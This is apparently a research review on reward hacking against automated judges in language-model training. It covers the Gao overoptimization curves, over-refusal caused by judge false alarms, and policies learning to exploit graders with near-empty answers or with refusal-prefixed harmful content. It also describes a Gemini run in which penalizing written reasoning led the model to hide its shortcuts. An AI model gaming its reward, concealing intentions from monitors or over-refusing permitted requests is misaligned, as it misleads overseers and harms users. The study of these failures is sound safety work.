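### The overoptimization curves

Concern about optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward is older than language model judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard measurements. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, replaced human labelers. Smaller reward models, called proxies, learned from the gold model's preferences. The researchers then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave it.

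The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

choosing the best of n responses: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the initial benefit, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The benefit peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Larger policies gained less but did not overoptimize more.

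The three-response example follows a similar curve. The share of refusals rises from 70% to 99.6% at a KL divergence of 0.36, then falls to 3% at 6.6. Choosing the best of about 2,000 responses also gives a divergence of about 6.6, which makes sense because a sample that large would usually include a flaw that occurs once in a thousand responses.

Gao and colleagues also considered a proxy whose score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. A fixed share of any lead in proxy score, such as that of the best of many outputs, is then error, and the rest is a real gain. Such noise therefore slows progress but can't reverse it. Since the measured gold scores did fall, the proxies must have had other errors too. Similarly, in Rad and colleagues' theory, errors that are independent of everything but the truth can't turn good training into bad as long as J is positive.

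Later work has changed parts of this picture. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one and confirmed it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. With M human comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

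so the budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, which supports a budget 1.5 times as large and a gain only 1.2 times as large. The rule covers reward models trained on preferences. A judge that works from written instructions has no M to put into it.

The evidence on KL penalties is also mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. In a more recent experiment with a small language model judge, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a KL penalty prevented severe reward hacking, but another method led to a better final model.

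*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how well the penalty works depends on how the reward's errors are distributed. If very large errors are common enough (a heavy tail), some policies can earn unlimited reward while being no better than the starting model. The reward models tested did not seem to have heavy tails. A safety judge that scores from 0 to 1 can't have them, since its errors can't exceed 1. But in the three-response example, an error of 1 was enough to affect the trained model, because it always favoured the same kind of response.

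### False alarms teach the policy to refuse

If the judge flags harmless answers to certain questions, the policy learns to stop giving those answers. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, describe this over-refusal as a common side effect of safety training. Judges that react to alarming words are one likely cause. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tested a new guard classifier on prompts that included harmless ones with harmful-sounding language. The classifier wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless prompts, an improvement on an earlier model.

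Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child. Before training, the policy answers 90% of the time and refuses the rest. The judge wrongly flags 20% of the answers at random, perhaps because they mention overdoses, and never flags a refusal. The average reward is therefore 0.8 for answering and 1 for refusing. Under the KL formula, the trained policy answers 55% of the time at β = 0.1 and 6% at β = 0.04. Although the judge is right about most of the answers, its errors shift the policy towards refusing because they only lower the reward for answering.

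GRPO can magnify the judge's errors. If the judge flags one of eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that in mathematics, the few remaining failures received increasingly negative advantages as accuracy improved. When the judge wrongly flags a few good answers, those answers receive the largest corrections in the group.

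A reward for helpfulness can counteract this if it is large enough. In the paracetamol example, adding a bonus for answering would give the answer a higher average reward than refusing only if the bonus exceeded 0.2. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 multiplies helpfulness by safety, so the answer would get the higher average reward as long as the refusal's helpfulness score was less than 80% of the answer's.

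Over-refusal is also easy to overlook in the judge's statistics. As the policy stops answering questions about overdoses, the judge has fewer of those answers to flag wrongly, and its false-alarm rate on the policy's responses falls. To detect over-refusal, a developer has to keep testing the policy on harmless questions and count how many it answers.

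## Which judge errors do models learn to exploit in training?

Researchers must know which rewarded responses were actually good to recognise exploitation in a real training run. Most controlled runs therefore use judges of mathematical correctness, because a program can check each answer against the known solution without feeding the result back to the policy.

The same mechanism should apply when the judge scores harm. GRPO uses only the rewards, so a harmful response that passes the judge gets the same advantage as a wrong maths solution that passes. But the error rates and the speed of exploitation in maths can't be applied to safety training. A small model often can't solve a maths problem, so fooling the judge with a wrong answer may be its only way to earn the reward, whereas almost any model can refuse a dangerous request. Exploitation is therefore probably less likely in safety training,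 at least where the reward doesn't also depend on helpfulness.

### More accepted answers, but no more correct ones

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, much as a safety judge has no reference answer for harm. The reward was the judge's probability that the solution was right, rescaled. Wang ran each of 12 policy-judge pairings two to four times, without a KL penalty.

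The table shows the smaller policy's results on 200 problems kept out of training. It solved 33% of them at the start. The judge's quality, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Quality | Answers accepted, before → after | Answers correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
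| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 9% |

The share of answers the judge accepted rose during training in all 11 pairings of policy and judge for which Wang recorded it. Averaged over repeated runs, no pairing gained more than 4 percentage points in accuracy at any point in training, and several lost far more than 4 points. By the end of training with the 3B Qwen judge, at least 66% of the smaller policy's answers were wrong but accepted by the judge.

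Before training, this judge accepted 80% of correct answers and 27% of wrong ones at the cut-off Wang used, giving it a J of 0.53. A judge with the same J but random errors would have slowed learning, not reversed it. Late in training the judge accepted 86% of wrong answers, so its J was at most 0.14.

The accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. For example, the 7B Qwen judge passed a solution whose only error was in the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The policies already wrote wrong solutions most of the time, and the judge already accepted some of them, so the policies did not need to discover a trick.

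To test whether the judges caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points on 500 unseen problems, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges had caused its flat accuracy. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so its failure to improve under the judges may come from the short training recipe. The recipe can't explain its collapse under the weaker judges, because its accuracy was 32% after training with true rewards.

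A developer who looked only at the training responses could have missed all this. In 11 of the 12 pairings, accuracy on those responses rose early in training, for example from 24% to 39% with the 3B Qwen judge and the smaller policy. In the four pairings that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the policy sampling less randomly. It gave its most probable answer more often, but that answer was no more likely to be correct than before.

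### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy?

Wang measured the depth of exploitation by how far the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose towards 100%:

depth = (w − w₀) / (1 − w₀)

Here w₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training, and w is the share it accepted in steps 101 to 150. Across the 12 pairings, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with judge quality, so policies tended to exploit better judges less. The confidence interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14 and should be wider still, because several pairings share a judge or a policy. Within each model family, the policy exploited the larger judge less deeply. Across families, size predicted depth poorly, with depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 for the three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

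A rival view, which Wang traces to Kenton and colleagues (2026) and Engels and colleagues (2025), is that exploitation depends on the gap in capability between the judge and the policy. If so, a developer has to improve the judge every time the policy gets better, whereas a good judge can remain in use as policies improve if exploitation depends on the judge's own quality.

Wang defined the gap between judge and policy as logit(judge quality) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)), and chose two comparisons in advance. The first compared the smaller policy trained against the 3B Qwen judge, a gap of 2.40, with the larger policy trained against the 7B Qwen judge, a gap of 1.49. If the gap determines when exploitation happens, it should not happen sooner with the smaller policy, where the gap was larger. But exploitation reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps with the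 smaller policy and about 90 with the larger one. The second comparison also went against the gap explanation.

These comparisons are suggestive, but the full data do not distinguish between the two explanations. With only two policies, the gap equals the judge's quality rescaled, plus a constant for each policy, so the two mostly rise and fall together. The correlation between depth and the gap was −0.30, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00.

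The gap view also mainly concerns judges weaker than the policy, and Wang did not have a clear example of one. The only judge smaller than its policy solved 58.5% of the problems, against 61% for the policy, and came from a different model generation. That pairing showed no sign of a gap effect. None of these runs covers the case of a laboratory whose new model is clearly more capable than its judge.

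### Near-empty answers

A judge can also have flaws that an ordinary accuracy test does not detect. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that many judges could be made to mark near-empty answers correct, such as a single punctuation mark or the opening words of a solution with nothing after them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes how policies trained against such a judge have since learned to produce these answers instead of solving the problem. But in the same earlier work, one judge often accepted such answers in tests, yet the policy trained against it did not exploit them. Puzzlingly, a more accurate judge fine-tuned from the first did lead to exploitation.

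Lyu and colleagues explain this with exposure. GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, so

exposure = (share of responses with the pattern) × (share of those that the judge wrongly accepts)

For harm, the second factor is the missed-harm rate on that kind of response. Suppose 2% of a policy's responses put an apology before harmful instructions, and the judge passes half of them. With 256 responses per training step, about 2.6 of these earn a reward each step. If another 0.05% present harmful instructions as a history lesson and the judge passes 95% of those, only about 0.1 per step earn a reward. A developer who ranked the flaws by missed-harm rate would fix the history lessons first, although the policy would probably exploit the apologies much sooner.

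The ordinary mistakes in Wang's runs had very high exposure by this measure. When the smaller policy was paired with the 3B Qwen judge, about three quarters of the early training responses were wrong, and the judge accepted 27% of wrong answers. Roughly 13 of the 64 responses in each early step were therefore wrong and rewarded.

### Predicting the first exploited pattern

To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues collected 14 known kinds of degenerate answer, including near-empty answers, gibberish, bare claims that the answer is right, and text addressed to the grader. The judges compared each answer with a reference solution, which is an easier task than judging safety. The policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

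This policy produced one of the patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such responses per step. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy briefly on examples of the patterns before reinforcement learning. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers and replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with examples of each pattern. They made three starting policies this way, rotating the percentages so that each pattern appeared at each percentage in one of them. Together, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the answers.

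The policy then trained for 300 steps in each of 36 main runs, with seven different judges used across the runs. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted rose by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The last column of the table shows how well each measure separated exploited from unexploited patterns in 24 of the runs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

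| Measured before training | Runs in which the top-ranked pattern was the first exploited | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's error rate on the pattern | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of producing the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

In 5 of the 12 runs, the pattern the model exploited first ranked highest on the product of the two factors but not on either factor alone. The judge's error rate still separated exploited patterns from the rest nearly as well as exposure did. Exposure was mainly better at predicting which pattern the model would exploit first.

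The value for ordinary accuracy is below 0.5, so in these runs the policy tended to exploit a judge more when it was more accurate. The fine-tuned judge from the earlier puzzle was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for its base model. But the fine-tuned judge accepted one near-empty answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the base model. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the base model in one.

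This is consistent with the finding that exploitation was shallower with better judges. Wang's policies exploited judge errors on ordinary wrong solutions, which an accuracy test covers, but such a test has no near-empty answers and so can't show how the judge treats them. Newer judges may have fewer such flaws, but the improvement is uneven. Qwen3.8-27B accepted hardly any of the planted answers, while Qwen3.6-35B accepted one near-empty answer on 85% of problems.

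Planting the patterns makes the evidence causal but somewhat artificial. The researchers chose amounts that differed by a factor of 13, which gave the policy's habits a large influence on the result. The 12 runs with exploitation also began from only three starting policies. In six more runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. Exploitation also began within the window that exposure predicted each time, though before its midpoint.

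In the other test, they used a rule to block one pattern in each of four runs, as a developer might patch a known flaw. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, and the judge's error rate predicted it in none. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, the policy exploited another one, starting 10 and 20 steps later. Patching one pattern therefore helps little if the next has almost as much exposure.

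A developer could plant such patterns by accident. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which fine-tuning on data with about 1% cheating examples was enough to make cheating return in reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the same judge filters the training examples and supplies rewards, so harmful examples that it misses would train the policy to give the kind of response that the judge later rewards. None of these studies tested that combination, but it would raise both factors of exposure.

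### How long exploitation takes, and what comes after it

Exploitation began after a pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times, and it began about twice as early when exposure (the number of rewarded responses per step) was twice as high. In the main runs, models did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Those runs lasted only 300 steps, so exposure below this threshold is not necessarily safe in every training run. If a few hundred rewards are enough, a pattern rewarded 0.03 times per step would reach that number after roughly 8,000 steps, or sooner with more responses per step.

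Exposure also describes only the policy before training, so it can't be used to predict what happens after the first pattern spreads. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern overtook the first and had replaced it by step 300. In all three, the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. Under GRPO, a pattern becomes more common only if its acceptance rate is above the group's average. At the start that average is low, and the most frequent pattern spreads first. Once that pattern fills the groups, only one that the judge accepts even more often can still spread. A rare pattern with a very high missed-harm rate may matter more in a long training run than its initial exposure suggests.

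All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even though some patterns had several times as much exposure there as the least exposed pattern that was exploited on hard problems. The likely reason is that GRPO gives a large advantage to a rare pass. Early in training, the more easily fooled judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and almost two thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came partly from different collections, which could explain some of the difference.

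In safety training, the equivalent of a hard problem is a dangerous request for which the judge passes few of the responses from the model being trained. A model that still complies with most dangerous requests would face many such cases early in training, when a single disguised answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. A model that already refuses almost every time would be closer to the easy case, as long as the judge gives yes-or-no rewards and consistently passes refusals.

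### Biases planted in a rubric judge

Open-ended tasks need a judge with a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a separate group from the Wang of the 12 pairings, studied such rewards by planting the error in the judge instead of the policy. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the response against the rubric and a second checks for a chosen feature:

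reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise of the response itself and a fixed layout. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction-following and on health questions, with one feature per run. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessings in instruction-following and the fixed layout in health answers. The researchers suspect these features were too rare for the policy to find in time, which fits the exposure account.

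The time until exploitation ranged from 68 to 478 steps and was shorter when the feature tended to appear in responses that were good anyway. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in successful responses divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones. The table shows the instruction-following runs. Its last column gives the trained model's score on a separate instruction-following test, where the model scored 31.7 before training.

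| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Fixed layout | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |

Their explanation is that training on good responses also makes the features of those responses more common, so the policy finds the bonus sooner. Six runs can't establish this, but the explanation suggests that a pattern can become more common during training before the policy begins to exploit it. In safety training, this could happen with apologies, which usually accompany refusals. Rewarding refusals makes apologetic openings more common, and some responses that open this way may still give harmful instructions.

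Exploitation seemed to spread faster when the policy could produce the feature more easily. When asked directly, the model produced the fixed layout in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. The fixed layout was the only feature that did not spread rapidly once exploitation began.

Exploitation did not always leave the model worse than before training. On a health benchmark, training without a bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. These losses probably exaggerate what a natural bias would do, because the bonus alone was worth about as much as a passable response (a rubric score above 0.5 counted as success in this study). The rubric score also came from a judge, so the separate tests are better evidence of harm to the model than the gap between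 the two rewards.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google found a similar problem in its own training, one it had not planted. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

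During training, the words the model used to discuss such shortcuts openly became 61% less frequent, but the shortcuts did not. Features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the words would have wrongly concluded that shortcuts had become much less common.

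In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, although with only one pair of runs, the difference could be due to chance.

The exploit did not have to be planted, partly because the model already produced it often. When training began, the model left one in nine of its shortcuts unmentioned, and a penalty that depends on what the reasoning mentions will miss most of those. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues' policy produced a degenerate answer about once in 9,000 responses.

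Google's penalty concerned shortcuts rather than harm, but a safety judge that reads the policy's reasoning could create the same incentive. If a judge like DeepSeek's safety reward model gives a lower reward when the reasoning states a harmful intention, the policy can raise its reward by omitting the intention and giving the same answer. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 ignores the reasoning, so it puts no direct pressure on what the policy writes there, but its judge also can't use a harmful plan in the reasoning as evidence.

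## What happened when safety judges were used as rewards?

Lee and colleagues studied the commercial judge Jev in what is probably the most detailed test so far of a safety judge used as a reward. No program can check the responses a judge passes in safety training, so the researchers had two other judge models and two human annotators check them.

### Jev and its confidence threshold

TypeSafe opened early access to Jev in September 2026. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence, the company describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM" but has not published its architecture or training data. Jev's answers are nearly repeatable; when researchers repeated the questions in one test, 4 of 510 labels changed.

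*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats the probability Jev assigns to its verdict as its confidence, accepts confident verdicts and sends the rest to a stronger, more expensive model. Lee and colleagues adopted the same idea with a confidence threshold of 0.93, so a response counts as confidently passed if Jev puts the probability of harm at about 0.07 or less. They call a harmful response that passes this way a confident miss, and no second judge will check it.

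They propose checking a judge in four stages.

| Stage | What the developer does | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Freezes the wording of the question and the threshold | Confident verdicts must be at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled responses |
| Offline | Scores human-labelled responses | Whether the errors are missed harm or false alarms |
| During training | Has two reference judges measure confidently passed harm, early and late | A significant fall passes, a significant rise fails, and anything else goes to the last stage |
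| Audit | Has people label responses from late in training | How many confident passes people call harmful |

Only the first rule was fixed in advance. The others are recommendations drawn from the results, so a run that "passed" them did not meet criteria chosen beforehand.

The offline stage produced the confident misses mentioned earlier, 30 among 267 harmful responses, and no confident false alarms. Jev's confidence was below the threshold on 19.4% of the 1,609 responses. Of the remaining verdicts, about 1,297, 97.7% were right. A judge can therefore meet a 95% accuracy rule while confidently passing one harmful response in nine. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would cut the confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses but send 63% of all responses to the second judge.

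Jev rarely changed its verdict that a response was harmful when an opinion, a claim of authority or a claim of safety was added to the end. At most 1.7% of these verdicts changed, and none of the confident ones did. The test didn't cover apologies at the start of a response.

### Share and amount

During training, Lee and colleagues tracked two quantities. The share is the fraction of harmful responses that the judge confidently passes. It is a missed-harm rate that counts only confident misses. The amount is the same count divided by all responses to harmful prompts, so

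amount = (fraction of responses that are harmful) × share

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses to harmful prompts early in training and another 1,000 late in training. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes.

| | Early | Late, first run | Late, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Confidently passed | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Share | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Amount | 1.0% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

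In the first run, training reduces both the harm that the judge catches and the harm that it misses. The share of harmful responses that the judge misses doubles only because the harm it catches falls faster. In the second run, the policy learns to produce more of the harm that the judge misses. Lee and colleagues call the first outcome concentration and the second escape. A developer could not tell the two apart from the share alone, which would lead them to reject both runs, or from the total number of harmful responses alone, which would lead them to accept both.

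### Six rewards

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained for 300 steps. Harmful requests made up 40% of the prompts, and the rest were borderline or ordinary requests. The basic reward for responses to harmful requests was one minus Jev's probability of harm. One variant added a reward for helpfulness on the other prompts, and another rounded Jev's probability to a yes-or-no verdict. Two more also used gpt-4o-mini, one for every response to a harmful request and the other only for those on which Jev's verdict was uncertain. The last replaced Jev with the guard classifier WildGuard.

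Each main set-up ran twice with different random seeds. The table gives the Llama results according to Qwen3Guard, the main reference judge, for the first 50 steps and for the second half of training.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Harmful responses, early → late | Confidently passed harm, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 10.3% → 3.0%; 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.48% → 0.54%; 1.74% → 1.30% |
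| The same, with helpfulness elsewhere | 7.7% → 3.0%; 13.2% → 1.7% | 1.25% → 0.47%; 1.43% → 0.47% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 17.1% → 16.5%; 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.41% → 3.93%; 2.00% → 3.74% |
| gpt-4o-mini's verdict | 13.5% → 10.3%; 20.9% → 13.2% | 1.67% → 2.71%; 2.17% → 2.60% |
| Jev's probability, gpt-4o-mini if unsure | 11.1% → 14.3%; 15.0% → 11.6% | 1.58% → 2.59%; 1.65% → 2.27% |
| WildGuard's probability | 8.8% → 0.4%; 10.1% → 0.6% | 0.27% → 0.21%; 0.16% → 0.21% |

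With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was significant in seven. These runs covered both policies and included the runs with a helpfulness reward and three with other training settings. The amount also fell in 10 of the 11 runs when measured with the second reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. However, the share usually rose. In the main run, it rose from 14.3% to 18.1% while the amount fell by almost two thirds.

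The calculation with disguised harm suggested that a weak KL penalty might let a policy switch to harm that the judge misses. The runs here show no sign of that. Two Llama runs with a penalty ten times as strong ended with 1.04% and 1.09% passed harm, between the main runs' 0.54% and 1.30%. But those two runs also used half the learning rate, and 300 steps may be too few for a rare pattern to spread.

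Rounding Jev's probability to yes or no reversed the result. The amount of passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points, and both increases were significant. A likely reason is that a yes-or-no reward gives a refusal and a passed harmful response the same score, while the probability can still score the refusal slightly higher. The problem didn't show up on HarmBench, where the rate of harmful answers to 300 requests fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have approved this reward.

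The rise was significant only on medical and mental-health requests, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points elsewhere. These requests made up about a tenth of the harmful prompts, so the others contributed most of the overall rise. Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and they could not confirm it with gpt-oss-120b. They also did not try the yes-or-no version of Jev on Qwen, and gpt-4o-mini's yes-or-no verdicts did not increase passed harm on that model. The evidence against yes-or-no rewards therefore comes from two runs of one model.

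### The WildGuard warning

Qwen3Guard labeled a smaller share of responses harmful in the runs rewarded by WildGuard than in any other runs, well under 1% late in training. But the share of responses that gpt-oss-120b labeled harmful and WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run (a significant increase) and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. By the end of the first run, WildGuard confidently passed 66% of the responses that gpt-oss-120b labeled harmful, up from 10%.

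Most of the responses behind the increase open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for, like the apologetic answer about the neighbour's email account. Here the pattern became more common during training without anyone deliberately introducing it. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. Both trained policies also scored worse than the original model on StrongREJECT, a separate benchmark with its own grader (0.046 and 0.031, up from 0.018).

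No human checked these responses, so some may contain only a harmless version of what the user wanted. The disagreement still matters to anyone planning to use a single reference judge. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are both guard classifiers, and a reference judge that shares the reward judge's errors will rate a run as safe even when it wasn't.

### Handing doubtful cases to a second judge

Sending Jev's uncertain cases to gpt-4o-mini brought no clear gain in safety on Llama, and the policy refused more harmless requests, even though the second judge should have made the reward more accurate. On Qwen, one of the two runs ended with 23.7% harmful answers on HarmBench, almost exactly the same rate as at the start.

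Human labels on 40 uncertain responses suggest why, although the responses came from runs that used Jev alone. Annotators labeled 9 of them harmful and 31 harmless. When gpt-4o-mini scored them afterwards, it caught 7 of the 9 harmful responses but also flagged 18 of the 31 harmless ones, for a Youden's index of only 0.20. In a run where gpt-4o-mini decides the uncertain cases, each false alarm gives a harmless response zero reward. The newer gpt-5.6-sol caught 8 harmful responses and flagged 8 harmless ones, for an index of 0.63, so a better second judge might have produced a better policy, but Lee and colleagues didn't train with one.

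A better second judge would not help with harmful responses that the first judge confidently passes, because it never receives them. It might not flag them even if it did. Annotators called 10 confidently passed responses harmful. When the researchers showed these to other models, gpt-4o-mini flagged none, and gpt-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged the same single response.

### What people found in the passed responses

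All the figures for passed harm come from reference judges. To check them, two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of the two Llama runs with the stronger KL penalty. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as "Unsafe" or "Controversial".

The final human label was "harmful" for only 8 of the 60 cases (13.3%, confidence interval 5.0% to 23.3%), and for 2 of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labeled unsafe. Lee and colleagues conclude that reference judges overstate the amount of confidently passed harm by a factor of seven to nine. If so, the true amount at the end of these runs was closer to 0.1% than to 1%.

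That correction is uncertain because the annotators disagreed on 29 of the 193 responses they both judged, which is 85% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.21. One designated annotator's label settled each disagreement. If a harmful label from either annotator had been enough, 20 of the 60 would have counted and the overstatement would have been threefold, whereas none would have counted if both labels had been required. The annotators also followed MLCommons hazard guidelines, while Jev's question asked whether the content meaningfully helps cause harm, so some disagreement between people and judges may come from different definitions.

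The audit also suggests that the reference judge, Qwen3Guard, misses harm. Two of the ten harmful labels went to responses that both Qwen3Guard and Jev had called safe. After weighting, that is 0.1% of the responses both judges called safe, but this group is very large because it includes nearly all the refusals. The responses that neither judge flagged may therefore contain about as much harm as those the study counted as passed harm. Each estimate rests on only two responses, so both are very rough.

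An overstatement that stays constant during training would not affect the conclusion that passed harm fell. The audit can't show whether it stayed constant, because every audited response came from the end of training. Labelling a similar sample from the first 50 steps would have tested this.

### Safety, refusal and helpfulness

The next table compares the finished policies, with a slash separating the two seeds. The middle column shows how often the policy refused requests from OR-Bench-Hard, which sound alarming but are harmless. The last column shows how often gpt-oss-120b preferred the policy's answers to ordinary questions over the original model's.

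| Policy and reward | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Refused harmless requests | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Jev's probability | 4.0% / 15.3% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 23% / 34% |
| With helpfulness | 1.7% / 3.3% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59% / 53% |
| With gpt-4o-mini if unsure | 2.3% / 9.7% | 49.7% / 39.3% | 17% / 26% |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0% / 6.3% | 59.1% / 19.6% | 40% / 45% |
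| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | – |
| Jev's probability | 5.3% / 4.7% | 47.8% / 76.9% | 17% / 20% |
| With helpfulness | 2.7% / 11.7% | 70.2% / 26.6% | 44% / 47% |

Using Jev's probability as the only reward made both policies safer but worse at answering ordinary questions. On those questions the policy only had to avoid refusing, so a short, thin answer received as much reward as a good one. Llama's average answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 and 283. Adding the helpfulness reward prevented most of this decline and gave the best safety results on Llama, but it did not prevent over-refusal. One Qwen run went from refusing 18% of the harmless requests to 70%, even though the reward penalised refusal on borderline prompts throughout.

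Results varied so much between seeds that the ranking of the rewards is uncertain. They also varied widely within a run. A Llama run rewarded by gpt-4o-mini's verdicts gave harmful answers to 73% of the HarmBench requests at step 100 and 1.7% at step 200. The best Llama run fell from 11% to 1.7% in its last hundred steps. These figures come from HarmBench's own classifier, which Eiras and colleagues found tends to miss harm written as stories. Lee and colleagues trained only a small add-on to each model, and they caution that full fine-tuning, larger policies or other algorithms may give different results.

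### When the judge itself changes

TypeSafe released a new version of Jev during the study, so the researchers could test which checks a developer should repeat when a judge is updated. Rescoring all 4,324 offline responses cost 14 cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of responses, depending on the data set, and the new version had 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one.

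Their rule is to repeat the offline tests after every update to the judge, keep the old threshold if it still meets the 95% standard, and measure passed harm again in any run that uses the new version. Choosing a new threshold each time would be a mistake, because the original procedure would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86 for the new version on the basis of one or two of the 100 labelled responses. A developer who switches to a different judge has to repeat all four stages.

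All the Llama runs used the old version of the judge and all the Qwen runs used the updated one, so differences between the Llama and Qwen results could come from either the policy or the judge. The two versions agreed closely offline, so a large effect from the update is unlikely.

### A reward that measures satisfaction

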